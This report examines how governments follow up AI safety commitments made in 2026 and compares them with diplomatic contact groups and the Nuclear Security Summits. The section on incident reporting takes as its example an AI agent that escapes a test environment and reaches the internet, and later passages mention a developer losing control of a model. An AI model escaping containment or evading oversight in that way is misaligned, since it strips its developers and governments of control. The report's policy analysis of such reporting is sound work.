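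The whistleblower promise is the easiest for a follow-up group to check. Nine governments made it, and an official could email all nine to ask whether they have a confidential channel, then publish the answers on one page. The shared repository would also be easy to check, because anyone could look for it.

The clause closest to creating a follow-up group is in the passage on incidents, where the signatories "recognize the value" of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what its scope could be. ABC Color reported that the signatories would study the creation of such a mechanism, but the clause does not commit them to explore the idea or to create one. A government that wants a contact group could still use the clause to present its proposal as an answer to a question that all the signatories have called worth exploring.

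The declaration has no deadlines, which is a step back from the companies' pledge in Seoul. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the text lacks enforcement power, and adds that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Ministers had promised these limits, called thresholds, in Seoul two and a half years earlier.

The nine governments may also want different things from the common framework. Libnanews reported that Burnham offered the UK AI Security Institute's expertise and wanted to advance international standards through the G20. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Both positions fit the text, because the signatories did not say how much of the framework has to be common.

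### The G7's digital ministers

The G7's digital and technology ministers met online on 20 October, for the first time since their May meeting in Paris. They discussed how to share information about cyberattacks that involve advanced AI, and how to report and respond to them quickly, according to Jiji Press, a Japanese news agency. They also agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI's risks.

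The ministers' subject was narrower than the Call's, which could help. The governments already have agencies that handle cyberattacks and share warnings, so they can add AI to an existing routine. They also have a pressing reason to cooperate. Jiji Press mentioned a sharp rise in unauthorised access to Japanese companies' systems, to which AI misuse had reportedly contributed.

The G7 also includes the United States, which signed neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration. It has some experience of collecting information on AI, from the reports that companies submit under its Hiroshima process. But the ministers' second promise, to "consider" common methods, is weak, because a government can keep it by discussing them without adopting any. The G7 presidency also rotates every January. France held it in 2026 and the United States is next, so US officials will decide how much of the October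 agenda returns in 2027.

### The Network and its joint tests

The Network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the meeting, and the US AI Safety Institute became the first chair, according to *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Scientists from other governments attended as guests.

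The members agreed to work together on safety research, best practices for testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and including more countries. They left governance rules and the frequency of meetings for discussion in San Francisco. By November 2026 the Network had its present name, which replaces "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science".

Before the San Francisco meeting, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the Network's first joint test. They used Llama 3.1 405B, which was convenient for several governments to test because Meta had released its weights publicly. The institutes tested the model's general academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and its tendency to "closed-domain hallucination", which means adding claims that are not in the document it was given. The testers chose these topics to find out whether institutes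 in different countries could run a test together and get comparable results. None of the topics is a severe risk of the kind that worried ministers in Seoul.

The institutes found this difficult because small differences in method could change the results, as could the techniques engineers use to optimise a model, for example to make it cheaper to run. They identified some ways to reduce the problem and planned a broader exercise before the Paris summit in February 2025.

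This finding means that states that want to follow up a commitment by testing have to agree on methods before they set any threshold that depends on measurement. Suppose the signatories of the Paris Declaration agree on a threshold for how much a model can help with cyberattacks, and institutes in two countries test the same model. If one result is just above the threshold and the other just below, the developer will prefer the lower one. The governments could not settle which result is right without knowing whether the difference came from the model or from how each institute ran the test. The Network is the group best placed to work on shared methods.

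In San Francisco the members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many stakeholders, repeated over time and reproducible. Reproducibility is the hardest of these to achieve, given the joint test's results.

The Paris signatories "recognize the role" that the Network can play in making evaluations more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions, but they gave it no instructions, money or deadline. Membership is also an obstacle, because only four of the nine Paris states (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) were founding members in their own right. Finland and the Netherlands were connected to the Network through the EU, while Bahrain, Norway and Sierra Leone had no connection to it.

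At the founding meeting, governments and foundations also announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as fake images and audio. Promises with specific figures are rare in this field. The individual pledges add up to that total if only one year of the Australian and South Korean money is counted. South Korea's full pledge was the largest, at $7.2 million over four years. The US aid agency, USAID, had designated $3.8 million, but the American government closed the agency in 2025. A follow-up group could check these pledges without technical knowledge by asking each funder how much it had paid.

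### One incident, four agendas

The Call, the Singapore proposal, the Paris Declaration and the G7 agenda all include incident reporting, but with different scopes. Canada signed the Call and the Paris Declaration and belongs to the G7 and the Network. Based on the Call's signatories at launch, it is the only state in all four groups.

If an AI agent escaped from a test environment in Toronto and reached the internet, but engineers stopped it before it did any harm, Canada would report it as a near miss under Wong's proposal. Under the Paris Declaration, it would probably be an "AI control incident", or at least a precursor of harm. Signatories of the Call want reports of serious safety incidents, so officials would have to decide whether this one was serious. The G7 ministers discussed cyberattacks, which may not include an escaped agent that attacked nobody.

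Canadian officials could write two or three reports on the same event for overlapping groups of governments, or they could assume that a report to one group was enough. The second is more likely if the same small team handles all the reports. A single form with a few boxes to tick would solve most of this problem, and the Paris signatories have said they see value in aligning how they classify incidents. But so far each group has worked on the subject separately.

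The overlap has some value because the groups are trying different memberships and scopes, and nobody yet knows which will get governments to report. The G7 may exchange more sensitive information because it has only a few members, while a larger group may learn about more incidents. It would help if at least one official had the job of comparing the groups.

### The steps that no group owns

The table shows what each group had in place in autumn 2026, except for the Network, whose entries describe its founding in 2024.

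| | The Call | The Paris Declaration | G7 digital ministers | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | Finland and Norway | France | France, which held the G7 presidency | The United States, as first chair |
| Members | 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September; 29 or 30 countries by 28 October | Nine states and nine or ten companies on 10 November | The seven G7 states | Nine countries and the EU |
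| Way of joining | A country's leader endorses the text | A state, company or other organisation endorses the text | Closed list | Left open |
| Working groups | Experts from interested states, with no start date in press reports | None in the text | None in press reports | Topics: synthetic content, model testing, risk assessment |
| Public records | The text and the launch signatories | The text, in two wordings, with conflicting lists | A short press account of what ministers agreed | Mission statement, statement on risk assessment, summary of the first joint test |
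| Next fixed date | None in press reports | None in the text | None in press reports | Left open |

By comparison, the EU's heads of government have a date for their next discussion of AI. They will meet in Alden Biesen, Belgium, on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The discussion covers investment and industry as well as safety, so it is no substitute for a review of commitments, but it gives officials in 27 capitals a deadline for briefing their leaders. The next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027, could provide a similar deadline for the Call and the Paris Declaration if their conveners agreed to report there.

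Each convener publishes its own text, but nobody keeps a record of commitments from one text to the next. The Paris declaration lists the Seoul commitments and the Call among the efforts that laid its groundwork, but it doesn't mention that several companies had yet to deliver the frameworks promised in Seoul, or what the five states that signed the Call at its launch had done about it since.

Nobody has assigned responsibility for the commitments or set dates for them. The British and Norwegian ministers showed that assigning responsibility takes little effort when they named a ministry in each country. France could ask each of the other eight Paris states to name one responsible office, and Finland and Norway could ask the same of the countries behind the Call. Governments may hesitate to set dates, because a date makes failure visible. They could start with dates for the promises they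 can keep on their own, such as the whistleblower channels.

States have made the most progress on gathering evidence. The Network has experience with joint testing, the Paris signatories have promised a repository, and Singapore has proposed a way to collect incident reports. However, a test measures a model, and many of the commitments are about what companies and governments do. For example, an institute can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but someone would have to check inside the company to find out whether the developer can shut the model down during training.

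No group has a procedure for peer review. A video call with leaders from 31 countries is too large for governments to question one another about details. The experts who are to work on the Call have been asked to study safer use and possible mechanisms, not to review their own governments. The Paris group is small enough for such questions, but companies also take part, and a minister may not want to admit a missed promise in front of firms the ministry oversees.

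Without a review, no one has findings to act on. Finland and Norway are in the best position to start one because they have already brought signatories back for a second meeting. At a third meeting, they could ask each government to report on one of its promises.

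## What have contact groups achieved in other fields of diplomacy?

Most groups working on AI commitments are only a few months old, so it is too early to judge them by results. Older groups dealt with wars and piracy for years, and enough is known about four of them to compare their aims with the outcomes. These four were good at getting governments that had been acting separately to agree on a common plan. Carrying out the plan usually took force, money or a change in world politics, which the groups did not control.

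### Namibia: a plan that waited ten years

South Africa had ruled Namibia since the First World War and refused to leave after the UN ended its right to govern there in 1966. SWAPO, the Namibian liberation movement, was fighting a guerrilla war, and African states wanted the Security Council to impose sanctions on South Africa. The Western powers opposed broad sanctions, but repeatedly vetoing them was embarrassing.

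In 1977 the five Western states then on the UN Security Council offered to negotiate over Namibia's independence. Their diplomats went back and forth between the South African government, the Namibian independence movement SWAPO and the neighbouring African states that had influence over SWAPO. They worked outside the Council but kept the UN Secretary-General informed. By April 1978 they had a plan for a ceasefire, a South African withdrawal and elections under UN supervision. The Council endorsed it that September in Resolution 435.

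Little happened for the next ten years. South Africa stalled, and from 1981 the United States linked South Africa's withdrawal to the departure of Cuban troops from Angola. France objected and suspended its participation in the group in 1983. The deadlock broke in 1988, when the war in Angola had become too costly for everyone involved and the Soviet Union wanted fewer commitments abroad. The United States mediated an agreement between Angola, Cuba and South Africa. The UN began to carry out Resolution 435 in April 1989, and Namibia became independent in March 1990.

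The negotiators of 1988 did not have to write a plan, because the group had supplied a detailed one that the main parties had already accepted in principle. The group did not get South Africa out of Namibia, and by 1988 it had been largely inactive for years, but its plan was still available because the Council had adopted it.

### El Salvador: four friends and a mediator

El Salvador's government and the FMLN rebels had been at war for about ten years when the UN began to mediate in 1990. The rebels were wary of the UN because the United States, which armed the government, had a veto in the Security Council. Whitfield explains that they wanted other states involved as a counterweight. Mexico, Colombia and Venezuela had already tried to make peace in the region. Spain joined them because it was active in Latin American diplomacy and had ties to the European Union.

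De Soto, the UN mediator, led the talks and briefed the four governments, which used their own contacts to persuade the two sides. Mexico put the most pressure on the rebels. The United States, which was not one of the four and was at first sceptical of the talks, later put the most pressure on the government. The two sides signed an agreement at midnight on 31 December 1991, as the Secretary-General's term ended, and the war did not resume.

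It is hard to say how much of this the friends brought about. The Universal Rights Group's *What are friends for?* considers the group a positive force, but says the conflict was reaching an ideal point for mediation anyway. The Cold War was ending, and a large rebel offensive in 1989 had shown that neither side could win. The friends' clearest contribution was to give the rebels some assurance that the UN process would not simply follow American wishes. They also gave de Soto a way to reach people who would not have listened to a UN official.

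The success made the model popular. Between 1992 and 1995, states formed similar groups for Haiti, Georgia, Guatemala and Tajikistan, with very mixed results.

### The former Yugoslavia: the powers negotiate with one another

By early 1994 the war in Bosnia had lasted two years and several international peace plans had failed. The outside powers disagreed about the plans and sympathised with different sides, so each side could hold out for better terms. That spring the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and Germany formed a contact group, which Italy later joined. Whitfield recounts that the founders did this partly to get around the UN. Their officials settled their differences away from the Security Council's attention and then presented the warring sides with a common position.

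That summer the group proposed a map that gave 51% of Bosnia to a federation of Bosniaks and Croats and 49% to the Bosnian Serbs. The Bosnian Serbs rejected it, and the war went on for more than a year. It ended after NATO air strikes, a Croatian and Bosnian ground offensive, and American-led talks in Dayton, Ohio, in November 1995. The Dayton agreement kept the 51–49 division.

As in Namibia, the group failed to impose its formula, but the formula survived. Keeping Russia in the group also made it harder for the Bosnian Serbs to play Russia off against Western governments. But such a group can act only on what its members agree about. When they later disagreed over whether Kosovo should become independent, the UN envoy Martti Ahtisaari had little success mediating among them.

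### Somali piracy: a large group with a practical job

In 2008, pirates off Somalia made more than 100 attacks, seized more than 40 ships and held the crews for ransoms of a million dollars or more. Several navies had sent warships, but no organisation brought together the navies, the courts that might try captured pirates and the shipping companies. In December 2008 the UN Security Council encouraged states to set up a mechanism for cooperation, and on 14 January 2009 representatives of 24 governments and five international organisations met in New York as the Contact Group on Piracy off the Coast of Somalia (CGPCS).

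The Contact Group on Piracy off the Coast of Somalia (CGPCS) had unusually open membership. Its 2009 founding statement offered a place to any state or international organisation that made "a tangible contribution to the counter-piracy effort", and to any country seriously affected by piracy. By 2013, nearly 80 countries and organisations were participating, according to the US government broadcaster Voice of America. China, Russia and the United States participated from the start, and shipping companies' associations joined the discussions.

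The founders divided the work among four working groups and put one state in charge of each:

- The United Kingdom took military coordination and information-sharing.
- Denmark took the legal problems of arresting and trying pirates.
- The United States took the measures that ships could use to protect themselves.
- Egypt took diplomacy and public information.

A fifth working group later traced the pirates' money. At its second meeting, the CGPCS agreed to decide by consensus and to limit the working groups to making recommendations. At each meeting of the full group, held twice a year in the early period, the chair of each working group had to report what it had done since the last meeting and what it planned next, according to an account published by the Lessons Learned Project. This is more follow-up than any of the AI groups has arranged so far.

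The founders had also agreed on a small secretariat and asked organisations to contribute to it, but for years the group had no permanent secretariat of its own. A different state chaired each of the early meetings, while the United States kept the list of contacts and acted as an informal secretariat, according to USCG Proceedings, a US Coast Guard journal. In 2013 the participants decided to have someone compile the group's institutional memory. They gave the job to outside researchers, whose website also became the group's official site in 2015, according to the Lessons Learned Project.

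### What brought the attacks down?

The International Maritime Bureau (IMB) and the EU's naval force, EUNAVFOR, kept separate counts. The IMB, part of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), collects reports from ships around the world. Its totals for 2011 to 2013 appear in the ICC's *Somali pirate clampdown caused drop in global piracy, IMB report reveals* (2014), and its 2010 total in Fondation Pierre du Bois' *Europe's Fight Against Piracy*. EUNAVFOR used a narrower count. Its figures come from its own presentation (2012) and fact sheet (2014) and, for the 2012 attacks, from Bruxelles2's *0 boat hacked off Somalia in 2013. Hope it lasts!* (2013).

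| Year | Attacks, IMB count | Attacks, EU naval force count | Ships captured, EU naval force count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | More than 200 | 163 | 46 |
| 2010 | 219 | 174 | 47 |
| 2011 | 237 | 176 | 25 |
| 2012 | 75 | 34 | 4 by mid-May |
| 2013 | 15 | 7 | 0 |

The pirates' success rate fell before the number of attacks did. By the EU's count, they captured 27% of the ships they attacked in 2010 and 14% in 2011, although they attacked slightly more ships that year. Attacks then fell from 121 in the first half of 2011 to 55 in the second. One would expect this order if the spread of barbed wire, lookouts and private armed guards had made ships harder to board and the pirates had then given up trying. Armed guards may also partly explain which ships are hijacked today, since the two merchant ships that pirates hijacked in April 2026 had none on board, according to allAfrica's *Somali Piracy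 Returns* (2026).

Naval patrols also mattered, although attacks were still rising in 2010, when the EU force recorded the most disruptions of pirate groups. At its fifth meeting, the CGPCS credited the navies with a large reduction in hijackings in the Gulf of Aden, where pirates had taken only two ships in six months. But in the same period, the number of active pirate groups grew in the Somali Basin, a much larger area. Some pirates had probably moved to where there were fewer warships.

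Prosecutions are harder to assess. The EU force has handed over 177 suspects since 2009, and courts have convicted 145, according to EUNAVFOR's *Key Facts and Figures* (2026). These numbers are small compared with the hundreds of attacks, each by a boatload of men, but they exclude suspects caught by other navies. The people who organised and financed piracy largely escaped trial, and the CGPCS's *2022 Strategic Framework* (2022) acknowledged that the chief organisers had still not been brought to justice.

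Opinions differ about how much the contact group contributed to the decline in piracy. The IMB credited the navies, ships' own defences, armed guards and the stabilising influence of Somalia's central government, and did not mention the group. Bueger, Larsen and Schätzlein (2019), in *Towards a Maritime Security Architecture for the Western Indian Ocean*, called the group's work one of the key factors. But they wrote their review for the group, and Bueger had helped to coordinate its lessons-learned project.

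The two accounts are compatible, because the IMB listed what stopped pirates at sea and Bueger and colleagues examined how governments organised the response. Much of this work began before the group formed. The EU, NATO and others had begun patrols in 2008, the shipping industry had adopted a set of best practices, and Kenya was already prosecuting suspects. The group helped to spread the practices and kept the navies and the industry talking to each other.

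The group's most distinctive contribution was probably helping to bring pirates to trial. Navies had often released them because no state would try them. According to the Lessons Learned Project, the group's lawyers helped develop a system for transferring suspects to countries that would, and a UN trust fund, set up in 2010 to support the group's aims, helped pay for the trials. Without the group, navies and shipowners would still have had strong reasons to act. They would probably have duplicated more work and released more pirates, but nobody can say how many more ships would have been lost.

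### What happened to the group when the attacks stopped

The group began to scale back its structure soon after attacks declined. In 2014 it cut its five working groups to three, turned the legal group into a virtual network of experts, and began holding one full meeting a year instead of two. States in the region took on more of the work. Chairs began to serve terms of at least two years, and in 2018 the Indian Ocean Commission, an organisation of island states, became the group's secretariat in practice.

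Its participants found it much harder to agree on a purpose. In 2016 the Seychelles, as chair, circulated a paper asking whether the group should take on other crimes, cover piracy elsewhere or transfer its remaining tasks to other bodies. Each option had supporters, but none prevailed. The 2019 review advised the group to keep its focus on piracy and close two working groups that were dormant or had finished their work. Three years later, the strategic framework concluded that the remaining risk of piracy alone did not justify keeping the group. In January 2022 the participants widened its subject and renamed it the Contact Group on Illicit Maritime Activities (CGIMA).

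ISS Today's *Beyond piracy* (2022), by Bueger and Timothy Walker, criticised how long this had taken and warned that the new subject might cause shipping companies to lose interest. The companies had been a large part of what made the group useful, but drug smuggling and illegal fishing, which coastal states cared about most, were not priorities for them.

Another reason to keep the group, given in both the 2019 review and the 2022 framework, was that it could respond quickly if piracy returned. Piracy returned in late 2023. MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026) reports that the IMB counted eight incidents off Somalia in 2024, five in 2025 and thirteen in the first seven months of 2026. CGIMA's *La région resserre les rangs avec la communauté internationale* (2026) gives the successor group's much higher figure of 74 incidents since November 2023, so the group must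 use a broader definition.

According to Bueger's *Plenary of the Contact Group on Illicit Maritime Activities (CGIMA)* (2026), the group did not respond to the resurgence of piracy. CGIMA's *1st Strategic Consultative Meeting* (2025) records that the Seychelles took the chair again in February 2025 but did not hold its first meeting until that October. More than 130 people attended the full meeting in Mauritius in July 2026, when pirates were holding four ships and their crews. By 16 October, four of the year's hijackings had ended and one, of the tanker Asana, was ongoing, according to EUNAVFOR's *Update on the Piracy Incidents off the Northern Coast of Somalia* (2026).

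The navies had also moved ships to the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, so the weak response does not prove that the group was essential the first time. But the criticism is more credible coming from Bueger, one of the group's most consistent supporters. By 2026 the group had a regular chair and a professional secretariat, which it lacked in 2009, but governments no longer urgently wanted it to act.

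### When do such groups help?

Whitfield compared dozens of groups and found that most of the successful groups of friends had only four to six states. Small groups can keep secrets and act quickly. They also offend the states they leave out, so they face constant pressure to grow. The Friends of Angola had about twenty members by 2000, when a UN adviser cut the number to eleven. Whitfield found that groups of that size were useful for sharing information but too unwieldy for flexible work.

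The best size for a contact group appears to depend on whether it mainly needs confidentiality or contributions. The Salvadoran friends needed discretion to press two suspicious parties. The piracy group, which had nearly 80 participants, needed warships, courtrooms and cooperation from shipping companies, and more participants meant more of each. It still did the detailed work in smaller groups.

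Clear leadership also helps. Whitfield found that who leads matters less than whether everyone accepts the leader. In the talks on southern Sudan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States supported a Kenyan mediator and kept rival mediators away, and the parties made progress. At the 2006 talks on Darfur, outside governments gave the parties conflicting messages, which helped ruin any chance of success.

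A formal body can provide the legitimacy that an informal group lacks. In *Informal Groups of States and the UN Security Council* (2005), the political scientist Jochen Prantl argues that informal groups offer a way around the Council's constraints and give a voice to states with a stake in a conflict. One result is that solving a problem and giving the solution international legitimacy have increasingly become separate tasks. In the clearest example, five states drafted a plan for Namibia and the Council adopted it. Prantl's *The UN Security Council and Informal Groups of States* compares that case with El Salvador and Kosovo and describes the groups as agents of gradual change that helped the UN adapt after the Cold War without changing its charter.

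Whitfield's essential condition is that every member wants a settlement more than anything else it might get from the conflict. Groups fail to meet this condition more often than any other.

### Groups that mainly served their members

The United States started the Friends of Western Sahara in the early 1990s, with France, Spain, Russia and the United Kingdom as the other core members. Morocco had occupied the territory since 1975, and the UN wanted the people of Western Sahara to vote on their future. The friends disagreed about self-determination, and several valued good relations with Morocco more than a settlement. The group controlled how the Security Council handled the dispute but was of little use to the UN envoys trying to resolve it.

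In Georgia, the group of friends included Russia, which had strong interests in the breakaway region of Abkhazia. For years, most members were content to prevent open fighting without making much progress towards peace. In August 2008, Russia went to war with Georgia.

The "six plus two" group on Afghanistan (the country's six neighbours, Russia and the United States) did even worse. The UN envoy Lakhdar Brahimi had encouraged its formation in 1997 partly to reduce the flow of weapons into the country, but several of its members were supplying them. Brahimi resigned two years later and spoke of "bitter disappointment" with the group. In neighbouring Tajikistan, by contrast, the outside states wanted the war to end, and their informal group helped bring about a peace agreement in 1997.

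Sometimes a party to the conflict tries to choose the group. Early in Guatemala's peace talks, President Jorge Serrano began to put together a group of friends. The UN and the states involved needed careful diplomacy to replace it with one that the rebels could trust.

Groups that promote a general cause are closer to AI policy than groups formed around a single war, and they can also disappoint. Article 36's *With Friends Like These* (2023) found that the UN group of friends for the protection of civilians in war had failed to take active positions on core questions, and attributed this partly to the group's structure and composition. Article 36 campaigns for stronger protection, so it applied a demanding standard. But its finding agrees with Whitfield's observation that states have little to lose by joining a group of friends, because appearing to contribute can be almost as valuable to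 them as contributing. Governments that sign declarations on AI have the same incentive.

### The famous cases are a biased sample

The cases of Namibia, El Salvador, Bosnia and Somali piracy all ended in something like success, which is one reason people still write about them. Groups that dissolved after a few meetings are much less likely to be written about. Many of the best-informed accounts also come from people who took part in the groups or worked for them, as in the piracy case.

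A deeper problem is that states choose which conflicts get a group. Whitfield points out that groups of friends appear where several governments care about a conflict but no major power cares enough to insist on running the diplomacy itself. Some of these conflicts, including those in Central America, were easier to settle than most. Groups of friends were not prominent in many of the deadliest wars of the period, such as those in Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If peace follows a group more often than it follows other efforts, that may be because governments formed groups where peace was already likely.

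Some mediators have worked without a group. Kofi Annan led the mediation that ended Kenya's post-election violence in 2008, with support from many governments but no formal group of friends. In Sri Lanka, Norway chose not to form one because it prioritized its relationship with India, and the peace process there collapsed. These two cases don't establish whether a group helps, but they show that it is one option among several.

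Whitfield does not claim to have measured the effect of the groups. Two of the five factors in her comparison, the region and the parties to the conflict, are largely outside a group's control, and a third, timing, often is too. The evidence shows how groups can fail, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting that a new group, on AI or anything else, will succeed.

### What carries over to AI commitments?

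The piracy group's working method would need the least adaptation for AI. One government could handle incident reports, another access for outside evaluators and a third whistleblower channels, and each would have to tell the others at the next meeting what it had done. This would require no treaty and only a few officials in each country. It would also give the current AI groups the assigned tasks and dates they lack.

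The Namibia case suggests that a group can write a useful text before governments are ready to adopt it. A few interested states could now draft and publish the shared thresholds promised in Seoul, so that ministers would have something to work from if a serious accident or a change of government made them more willing to agree. Someone would have to keep revising the draft, because it would go out of date much faster than Resolution 435 did. A threshold that refers to the AI tools of 2026 may mean little by 2028.

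Governments could also divide the work of persuasion, as they did in El Salvador. France is better placed than Norway to press Mistral AI about its safety framework, and the United Arab Emirates has more influence over G42 than either.

The parties to AI commitments are very different, however. A peace mediator usually knows which government and armed groups have to sign, and can tell whether they have stopped shooting. AI commitments depend on private developers, some of which have signed nothing, and new ones can appear at any time. The piracy group worked well with private companies, but shipowners were the victims of piracy and benefited directly from protecting their own ships. An AI developer that delays a release for outside testing bears the cost itself, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Governments should expect less voluntary cooperation from developers than from shipowners,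 at least where safety is expensive.

Piracy was also easy to count, because a missing tanker is hard to hide and the IMB published totals that anyone could use to judge whether the effort was working. No organisation has comparable figures for AI incidents, and an AI company can keep quiet about an agent that escaped from a test. A contact group on AI would therefore have to help create its own measure of success, which is a good reason to start with incident reporting.

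Peace groups also had an end point, such as an election or the last step of a peace agreement. Follow-up on AI commitments has no such end point, because each new model can raise the same questions again. The Nuclear Security Contact Group, which follows up pledges from a series of summits, is a closer parallel in this respect. During a long quiet period, governments can send fewer people and participants can lose track of what the group is for, as happened in the later years of the piracy group.

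As a precaution, a contact group could agree in advance on what would trigger an emergency meeting. The piracy group's 2022 framework promised a rapid response if piracy became "a major threat to international transport" again, but members could still argue about whether thirteen attacks in seven months met that standard. An AI group could set a simpler rule, with the convener calling members together within three days if any of them reports that a developer has lost control of a model.

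## What kept nuclear security pledges going after the summits ended?

The closest precedent for the AI summits is the four Nuclear Security Summits, which US President Barack Obama began in 2010 and ended in 2016. Leaders of about fifty countries made voluntary promises to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, and most of them reported on their progress at the next summit. After the last summit, promises fared best when a treaty or an existing agency took them over. Forty states also formed a contact group to look after the summits' promises. It did some useful work in its first three years but had faded by 2025.

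### How the summits worked

In Prague in April 2009, Obama announced an effort to "secure all vulnerable nuclear material around the world within four years". Governments worried most about highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium, which terrorists might be able to make into a bomb. The summits dealt with civilian stocks, such as fuel for research reactors, but not military ones. The figures in the table come from *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*, an overview by the Arms Control Association, an American nonprofit.

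| Summit | Countries | Joint pledges | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, April 2010 | 47 | None | National pledges and a work plan |
| Seoul, March 2012 | 53 | 13 | Joint pledges and national progress reports |
| The Hague, March 2014 | 53 | 14 | A joint pledge to follow the recommendations of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Washington, March–April 2016 | 52 | 21 | Action plans for five organisations, and a contact group |

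Each leader had a sherpa, an official who prepared the summit for them. The sherpas met between summits and spent months negotiating a communiqué, the closing statement that every country had to accept. Leaders made their more specific promises separately. In 2010 they brought "house gifts", pledges that each country chose for itself. Norway, for example, promised $3.3 million over four years to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear security fund, and Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium.

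From 2012, groups of countries also brought "gift baskets", or joint pledges, to the summits. Any country could propose one, and the only real requirement was support from other countries, as Cann, Davenport and Parker explain in *The Nuclear Security Summit* (2016). Planning meetings included time for countries to present drafts and seek supporters. The baskets of 2012 and 2014 had between three and 35 signatories each. More than half of the 2014 baskets updated earlier ones, and many of these updates reported what the signatories had done and added steps for the next two years. In one case, a country that had not signed the 2012 version led the new one, so a joint pledge did not have to depend on its original sponsor.

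Progress reports were harder to introduce. At an early planning meeting for the Seoul summit, countries rejected a proposed reporting template. They resisted having to report on non-binding promises, and many officials thought good nuclear security meant secrecy. Even so, more than 90% of the participants submitted reports in 2012 and again in 2014, and only Egypt submitted none in either year. Each government decided what to include, which made the reports difficult to compare, but many of the 2014 reports were longer and clearer.

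Seventeen states offered a common reporting template in 2016. They argued in the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Consolidated Reporting* that the growing number of reporting mechanisms could burden governments. By then, most participants had already written two reports in their own way. The convener of an AI group might also do better to ask for a short letter first and propose a standard form later.

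At the final summit, in 2016, the participants agreed to support five voluntary action plans, one each for the UN, the IAEA, INTERPOL and two informal partnerships. The partnerships were the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States and Russia led together, and the Global Partnership against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which had begun in the G8. All five organisations already existed, so the participants did not have to create new ones, but none of the five took over all of the summits' work.

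### How many promises did states keep?

After the 2010 summit, the White House published a list of the national pledges. Most countries did not publish their own statements, so without the list outsiders would have had little to check. Cann, Davenport and Balza (2012), in an earlier report also titled *The Nuclear Security Summit*, followed up more than 60 pledges from the list and the American national statement. Working mainly from public documents, they found that about 80% were complete by February 2012. In the 2016 report by Cann and colleagues, the figure is more than 90% by the Seoul summit. The difference may come from the progress reports that governments brought to Seoul, a month after the earlier count ended.

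Both figures are high for voluntary promises, but governments had chosen the promises themselves and some had already kept them. Chile had shipped its 18 kilograms of HEU to the United States before the 2010 summit opened, and the United Kingdom had ratified a treaty on nuclear terrorism the previous September. The approaching summit may have hurried these decisions, but nobody needed to follow them up afterwards. The United States said it was speeding up its ratification of two treaties, but two years later Congress had still not passed the necessary legislation.

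Cann and colleagues did not try to score the communiqué, because it set few measurable goals and contained phrases like "as appropriate". The Paris Declaration on AI uses the same phrase in its promise on independent evaluation. An outside group counting compliance with that declaration would probably also have to leave out some of its most important parts.

Governments kept some difficult pledges. Ukraine removed the last of its highly enriched uranium by the Seoul summit, two years before Russia seized Crimea. The United States had agreed to help pay for the removal and for new research equipment, at an expected cost of more than $60 million. Across all participants, the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015, according to the 2016 report. The main treaty on protecting nuclear material had set rules for international transport, and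 26 participants ratified an amendment that extended those rules to domestic storage and use. The amendment took effect in May 2016, five weeks after the last summit.

For the 2016 report, Cann and colleagues profiled each country using its progress reports, IAEA documents and other public sources. They then sent the drafts to the countries' embassies in Washington, and several governments replied. A university or nonprofit could copy this inexpensive method for AI commitments, though it depends heavily on what governments say about themselves. The Arms Control Association's *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits* (2018) gives the largest total for the summits, more than 935 actions by 53 states, which has the same weakness. The total also doesn't show how many of the actions were as important as removing a country's uranium, and the 2016 country profiles include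 many workshops.

Much of what the summits achieved also lasts without further attention. Once a country has shipped its uranium abroad, it would have to acquire more to break its promise. Few AI commitments are this hard to reverse. A company can quickly weaken its safety framework, and several have weakened theirs since the Seoul AI summit.

### One joint pledge, from The Hague to Vienna

The United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, which hosted the summits, sponsored a gift basket in 2014 on strengthening nuclear security implementation. Thirty-five countries signed it. The statement dealt with an old gap in the rules. The IAEA had published recommendations on nuclear security since the 1970s, but no country had to follow them. The signatories promised that they would. According to NTI's *Joint Statement on "Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation" (INFCIRC/869)*, a guide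 by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, a country that subscribes makes four commitments:

- It accepts the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fundamentals, which cover twelve elements of a national system, such as laws, penalties and plans for responding to a theft.
- It meets the intent of the IAEA's more detailed recommendations and of a code of conduct on radioactive sources, including through its own regulations.
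- It keeps improving its system by assessing itself, periodically hosting peer reviews by foreign experts, and acting on what they recommend.
- It ensures that the managers and staff responsible for security are "demonstrably competent".

Subscribers can also choose from fourteen optional actions, such as improving cybersecurity at nuclear sites or lending experts for reviews abroad. Ernest Moniz, then the US energy secretary, called the arrangement "the closest thing we have to international standards". The IAEA's advice remained non-binding, but a government that kept its promise would write the advice into national law, which would bind the companies that run reactors.

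On 9 October 2014 the Dutch mission in Vienna asked the IAEA to send the statement to all its members, and the agency circulated it as Information Circular 869 (INFCIRC/869). This gave the statement a permanent place among the IAEA's numbered documents without committing the other members to anything. Any of them could now join by writing a letter. In November 2015 Jordan became the 36th subscriber and the first to join this way, according to the White House's *Update on Joint Statement on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation (INFCIRC 869)*. India followed in June 2016, as the IAEA's *Communication of 20 June 2016 From the Permanent Mission of India* (2016) records, and Switzerland joined in February 2020, bringing the total to at least 38.

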